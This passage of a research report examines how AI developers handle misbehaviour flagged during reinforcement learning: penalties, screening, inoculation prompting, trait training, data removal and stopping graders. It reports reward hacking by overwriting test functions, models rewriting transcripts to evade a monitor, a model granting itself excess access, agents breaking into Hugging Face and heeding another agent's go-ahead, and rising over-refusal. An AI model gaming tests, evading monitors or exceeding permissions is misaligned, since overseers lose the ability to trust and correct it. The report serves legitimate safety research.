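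If those remarks had disappeared, a monitor would probably still catch most harmful actions, because the model would still need to plan them in writing. But the developer would lose an early sign that the model had bad aims, and might then use the model's outputs to train later models. Redwood also pointed out that its verdict depends on trusting OpenAI, which kept some of the evidence private. The published evidence would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had reported selectively.

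Redwood thinks feedback spillover or fine-tuning on the outputs of earlier models could easily affect a model's reasoning more than small amounts of accidental grading. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, mainly because they don't distinguish sharply between their reasoning and their answers, so training on the answers shapes both. On this view, the pressure mostly changes a model's tendency to write down thoughts it doesn't need to write, and does less to improve its ability to do complex tasks without writing.

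### What developers do with flagged rollouts

Anthropic's stated policy in April was not to train against any monitor that reads reasoning or internal states. Besides the technical error, the company named one exception, which was that filters with access to the reasoning had screened some of the fine-tuning data taken from earlier models. Anthropic also does not directly train against the monitors that check reinforcement learning episodes.

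A test from the same report suggests that a model could otherwise learn to hide reward hacking from a monitor. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview transcripts of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably detected, and asked the model to rewrite them to be harder to detect. With one attempt each, none fell below the level at which the monitor would raise a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% did. Rewriting a transcript is easier than misbehaving undetected in a real task, but a training run allows far more than 50 attempts.

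*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors its agents in several successive layers: probes of the model's internal states, a reviewing model, automated investigations and a human response. OpenAI lets flagged samples keep their rewards to avoid giving agents an incentive to evade these monitors.

Training favours concealment if it withholds reward from rollouts that a monitor has caught cheating. Suppose a GRPO group contains eight attempts at a programming task. Three cheat and state the plan in their reasoning, one cheats without stating it, and four fail the tests. Each cheat earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0. The monitor flags only the three stated cheats.

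| What happens to flagged rollouts | Advantage of a stated cheat | Advantage of the unstated cheat |
|---|---|---|
| They keep their reward | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| The developer leaves them out of training | none | +2.00 |
| The developer sets their reward to 0 | −0.38 | +2.65 |

If the flagged rollouts keep their reward, training encourages stated and unstated cheating equally and gives the policy no incentive to stop stating its plans. Leaving them out favours unstated cheating, because the policy can then learn from no other successful attempts. Setting their reward to zero favours it even more. Whether the policy learns to conceal its cheating also depends on the conditions that Hochberg derived.

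The same table shows the drawback of keeping the rewards. All four cheats have a positive advantage, so training makes the policy cheat more, even though the developer knows about three of them. The developer has to stop this in another way, usually by correcting the tests, and until then the policy keeps learning from misbehaviour that the monitor has already found. The problem could be worse with harmful text, where such repairs are harder.

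Corrections can also put some pressure on the reasoning because, as Hochberg notes, a developer who relies on a monitor repairs only the flaws it reveals. Baker and colleagues corrected their environments this way, but they describe the pressure as very small and report finding no evidence of an effect. Anthropic tries to limit this problem by looking for the root cause of each flaw and by using separate data to detect flaws, choose remedies and train the model.

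Anthropic still penalises some misbehaviour in training. After Mythos Preview misbehaved in early internal use, for example by giving itself more access than a task allowed, the company added environments that penalise such actions. These environments reward the model only for avoiding the misbehaviour, not for completing the task, so a model that misbehaved covertly would gain nothing there. However, other environments in the same run still reward completed tasks.

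Some training pressure on a model's reasoning is unrelated to monitoring. A developer who shows the reasoning to users will want it to follow the same content rules as the answers, and one who wants cheaper answers may penalise long reasoning. For the first case, Baker and colleagues suggest showing users a summary written by another model, so that the original reasoning can remain unrestricted. They know of no similar solution when the pressure makes a model cheaper or more capable. The developer may then have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model to keep its reasoning useful to monitors, a trade-off they call a "monitorability tax".

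## Other responses to the same misbehaviour

Besides penalising misbehaviour found during training, a developer can change which rollouts the model learns from, the instructions in its prompts, the contents of its training data, or which good behaviour is rewarded.

| Response | What the developer changes | What then earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The score of flagged rollouts | Success that the monitor doesn't flag |
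| Screening | Which rollouts enter the update | Success that the monitor doesn't flag |
| Inoculation prompting | The training prompt, which now asks for the misbehaviour | Any success, including by misbehaving |
| Beneficial-trait training | A small share of the training tasks | Honest, careful or fair answers on those tasks |
| Data removal | The training data | The same as before, on the tasks that remain |
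| Graders for safe stopping | How graders score broken tasks | Spotting the fault, asking for clarification or stopping |

A developer can also repair the flaw that lets cheating succeed, but has to find the flaw first.

### Penalising or screening the same rollouts

In December 2025, researchers published the most direct comparison of the first three responses. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 medium and hard programming problems. The prompt named the function that checked each solution, `run_tests()`. The researchers deliberately let a solution overwrite this function by defining its own with the same name.

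The researchers didn't tell the model about the flaw, and before training the model tried to exploit it in only 0.09% of solutions. With no countermeasure, the model learned to cheat in every run, within about 80 to 100 of the 200 steps. On new problems, where the function had a different name, 79% of the trained models' solutions passed only the tests the models had written. Another 14% were correct but replaced the tests anyway. Some of the replacement tests did nothing, and others printed the results without checking them.

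A solution earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. The penalty took 3 points from any rollout that a monitor flagged, while screening left flagged rollouts out of the update altogether. The researchers tried both responses with four kinds of monitor:

- a perfect monitor, which ran the full set of real tests
- the same monitor with some of its verdicts flipped, which lowered its accuracy to 90% or 70%
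- a probe of the original model's internal states
- Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, as a judge.

They ran each setting three times. The table leaves out the monitors with flipped verdicts.

| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Result with a penalty | Result with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| Probe | About 80% | 0% cheating | One run in three learned to cheat |
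| Judge | About 50% | Most cheating prevented | Two runs in three learned to cheat |

Even with a perfect monitor, cheating rose slowly under screening. The monitor flagged only solutions that failed the real tests, so correct solutions that also replaced the tests kept their reward, and attempts to replace the tests became more common. The penalty worked against these attempts by making flagged rollouts less likely, whereas screening only discarded them.

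The arithmetic of GRPO shows why this matters more when the monitor makes mistakes. Suppose that 13 of the 16 solutions in a group cheat, the monitor flags 12 of them, and the other three solutions are honest but wrong. Under screening, the missed cheat has an advantage of +1.73, and no negative advantage on the flagged cheats offsets it. Under the penalty, the missed cheat's advantage rises to +3.87, but each of the 12 flagged cheats has an advantage of −0.26. The total push towards cheating is then +0.77, less than half as much as under screening. However, the missed cheat's larger advantage also strengthens the incentive to evade the monitor.

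The penalty failed in one run, which used the monitor that was 90% accurate. An honest but wrong solution usually earned 0.5 points for its formatting. A cheating solution earned 0.5 if the monitor flagged it and 3.5 if it didn't, for an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. So on problems the model couldn't solve, cheating earned more on average than an honest attempt. A penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average for cheating to −0.1, but it would also have deducted more points from honest solutions flagged by mistake.

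Screening failed in a different way. In one run with the probe, the monitor was eventually flagging more than half of the rollouts, which left few examples in each update. Correct solutions were rare, so the cheats the monitor missed soon dominated what the model learned.

### Monitor accuracy and coding ability

A monitor's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would learn to cheat. The probe was about 80% accurate and prevented cheating completely when used for a penalty, while the monitor with 90% accuracy allowed an average of 15%. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect early signs of cheating as well as completed cheats. The judge was right only about half the time, but it caught roughly 85–95% of the cheating, and most of its errors were false alarms.

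False alarms mainly reduced coding ability. Across all the runs, the monitor's accuracy correlated with the model's final score on problems without the flaw (0.83 for screening and 0.75 for the penalty). At the same accuracy, screening left the score about 2.3 percentage points higher (confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). As with SLUNG, mistakenly penalising harmless output does more damage than mistakenly leaving it out. A developer who doubts the monitor's accuracy therefore has to choose between screening, with a greater risk of cheating, and the penalty, with a greater loss of ability.

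With the perfect monitor, both responses produced models that programmed better than those trained in an environment without the flaw. The researchers couldn't explain this, but it means a monitor can make some mistakes before the model does worse than it would have without the flaw.

Some models also showed signs of having learned to evade the monitor. In runs where cheating broke out, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end. In one of these runs, solutions grew to more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge made many more errors. There were too few such runs to show that evasion caused the failures. Results also varied widely between repeated runs, and all came from one small model that didn't write out its reasoning. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how each response can fail than of how often it will.

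### Asking for the misbehaviour during training

Inoculation prompting leaves the reward unchanged. The developer adds a request for the misbehaviour to the training prompts, then removes the request when the model is in use. The developer hopes the model will learn to cheat only when asked.

Requesting the behaviour during training might work partly because it makes the behaviour common from the start, so training has less to change. Suppose the untrained model cheats half the time when asked to, and training raises this to 99%. The odds of cheating rise by a factor of 99. Without the request, the model starts at 0.09%, so training it to cheat 99% of the time would multiply the odds by about 110,000. If all of the 99-fold increase in the odds carried over to prompts without the request, the cheating rate there would rise from 0.09% to about 8%.

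The request also changes what the behaviour means, because a model that cheats on request is following instructions. If it cheats against the developer's wishes, it may learn that it is the kind of model that cheats. This might explain why MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a similar prompt made reward hacking less likely to spread to other misbehaviour.

In the December 2025 comparison, inoculation was less reliable than a penalty. The researchers tried requests that told the model its only aim was to pass the tests or invited it to exploit any loopholes it found, and some versions described the flaw explicitly. After they removed the request, some models seldom cheated, but others cheated on nearly every problem. Combining the instruction to pass the tests with a description of the flaw gave the best protection but also reduced coding ability the most. A developer who can describe the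 flaw can usually repair it, so this version is useful mainly when a repair would take too many resources.

The method also trains the model to misbehave on request. This may be acceptable for cheating on programming tests, which few users will ask for. The method is a poor fit for harmful text, because malicious users would ask for it.

The effect could also spread beyond prompts that contain the request. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested how well reinforcement learning can confine a behaviour to one kind of prompt. They rewarded gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, for answering harmful requests worded as mathematics problems, and penalised it for answering the same requests when they were worded plainly. After 60 steps, the model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of the requests disguised as mathematics, up from 8%. The rate also rose somewhat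 for requests disguised as code, but barely for plain ones. Inoculation prompting normally includes no penalty for misbehaviour when the prompt lacks the request, so it might confine the behaviour less well.

### Rewarding good traits

A developer can also reward behaviour that is incompatible with many faults, rather than discouraging a particular one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for what a good answer should do and which failures it should avoid. Answers that lacked the trait scored badly, so this training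 includes something like a penalty, but it also trains the model towards a better answer.

These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mix for reinforcement learning. The baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on the standard mix. The model trained on the traits did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and benefit to users, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. The model trained on the traits also did at least as well as the baseline on tests of science, mathematics and programming.

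The researchers then restricted the conversations to health. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, including several with no connection to medicine. On impossible programming tasks, for instance, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, and its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning rose from 59.5% to 66.3%. A gain on a test of general misalignment was too small to be significant. Conversely, a model trained without any health or science conversations improved on health tests.

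As a control, Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. None of ten representative tests improved significantly, compared with seven when they rewarded the traits. The gains therefore came from the reward, not the topics of the conversations.

The refusal rate also rose, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the safety tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. The extra refusals don't account for most of the improvement, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests in cases where neither model refused. But the everyday rate nearly doubled, so training on good traits doesn't avoid the over-refusal associated with penalties.

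Jagadeesh and colleagues were initially surprised that training on health affected unrelated behaviour, and they still can't explain how it happens. They suspect that many kinds of good behaviour depend on a few general tendencies. Scores on different safety tests vary together across OpenAI's models more than chance would predict, but the average correlation is only about 0.11.

Another possibility is that the model had become better at recognising tests or at working out what graders want. It beat the baseline on 14 of the 16 tests built from real user traffic, which are harder to recognise, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. This suggests that the improvement is partly real, though recognising tests may also have contributed.

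It is also unclear why the trained model resists later changes. A prompt telling the models to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but the trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. Further training on bad medical advice also did less damage to the trained model. However, the further-training experiment compared it with a model that had no reinforcement learning, so any long run of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect. The researchers also did not compare training on good traits with an ordinary harm penalty.

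### When misbehaviour still earns reward

Good traits offer little protection if the rest of training rewards the opposite behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues showed this with gpt-oss-20b. They first gave the model a character, using documents, examples and reinforcement learning based on a short constitution. The constitution's rules included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded the model for breaking those rules.

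In the experiment with disguised harmful requests, the character slowed the change but didn't prevent it. After 60 steps, the models with a trained character gave harmful answers to 60% of the disguised requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By step 120 they had reached about the same rate as the original. When the researchers continued to reward adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate at step 120 was still 65%. A version whose constitution had no rule against harm resisted about as well as the others, so the delay didn't come from that rule.

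The character did affect how the models justified their answers. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. The original model's reasoning included such an argument in 34% of its harmful answers and often contained no justification at all. A developer could watch for these arguments as a sign that training is rewarding the wrong thing.

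The second experiment used programming environments in which cheating earned reward. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with a trained character learned to cheat too. Mixing questions about the constitution into about a quarter of the training didn't reduce the cheating. But on short writing tasks unlike the training environments, the models with a trained character cheated about half as often as the original model.

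On impossible tasks drawn from real software projects, three monitors caught a smaller share of these models' cheating than of the original model's. But these models seem to have cheated on different tasks from the original, where any cheating would have been harder to notice, so the lower share isn't clear evidence of concealment.

Giving reasons for the constitution's rules also made little difference, unlike in *Teaching Claude Why*. But Khursheed and colleagues derived the reasons from loyalty to America, an odd basis for a rule against harm, so better reasons might have helped more. They trained each character once, on a single 20-billion-parameter model, and rewarded misbehaviour far more consistently than a real developer would by accident. Their results are best read as a warning that developers who train good character still have to find and stop the rewards for bad behaviour.

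### Removing dangerous material from the training data

The responses so far change what a model tends to do. A developer worried about what it *can* do may instead remove training data that teaches the dangerous skill. This is especially relevant to models with downloadable weights, because users can train them to stop refusing.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had received less training after pretraining, and Moonshot found that hacking ability rose steadily as it extended that training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the increase to security-related text in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

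Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test of recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
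|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the increase since Kimi K3. The rest presumably came from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, and from what the model had learned in pretraining. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a developer could achieve by also filtering the pretraining data.

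Outside tests also found that the model was still highly capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the released model with an Anthropic model from June on new simulated networks built for practising attacks. The two performed about equally well on three networks, and neither completed the hardest one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing data.

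Data removal gives a model no incentive to hide misbehaviour, because no reward depends on a monitor. Its weakness is that dangerous and useful skills often overlap. Someone who can find a flaw in a program to repair it has most of the skills needed to exploit it, so removing those skills completely would also make the model less useful to defenders. The method suits knowledge that has few legitimate uses and that a model can't easily work out from the rest of its training.

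### Rewarding a model for stopping

OpenAI had a different problem after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The company wanted capable agents, but these agents had rarely given up, even on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. As they spent more effort on reasoning, some tried increasingly risky strategies. Many continued for days after finding the expected answer because they had read online that the grader would also check how they got it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

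Training had probably contributed to this persistence. OpenAI reviewed an earlier training run behind the main model involved and found that training had reinforced attempts to find hidden files, inspect system settings and test the limits of tools, and that these attempts had become more common as the run went on.

OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders also reward the model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. The company is also building environments that teach agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, because some agents had dropped their objections once another agent told them to go ahead.

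OpenAI has published no results for the new graders. The theory of rewarding reports suggests that they could work if the developer checks enough reports to discourage false ones. Checking may be difficult for the tasks that mattered most in July. The models' failure to solve them doesn't prove that they were impossible, and some may have no known solution to compare with. A grader would then have trouble telling an agent that correctly recognised an impossible task from one that gave up too soon.

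Some of the misbehaviour depended on the test conditions as well as training. The agents had run without the system prompt and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that adding these could reduce attempts to compromise its infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is the quickest response because it leaves the weights unchanged, but it protects only the systems where the developer applies it.
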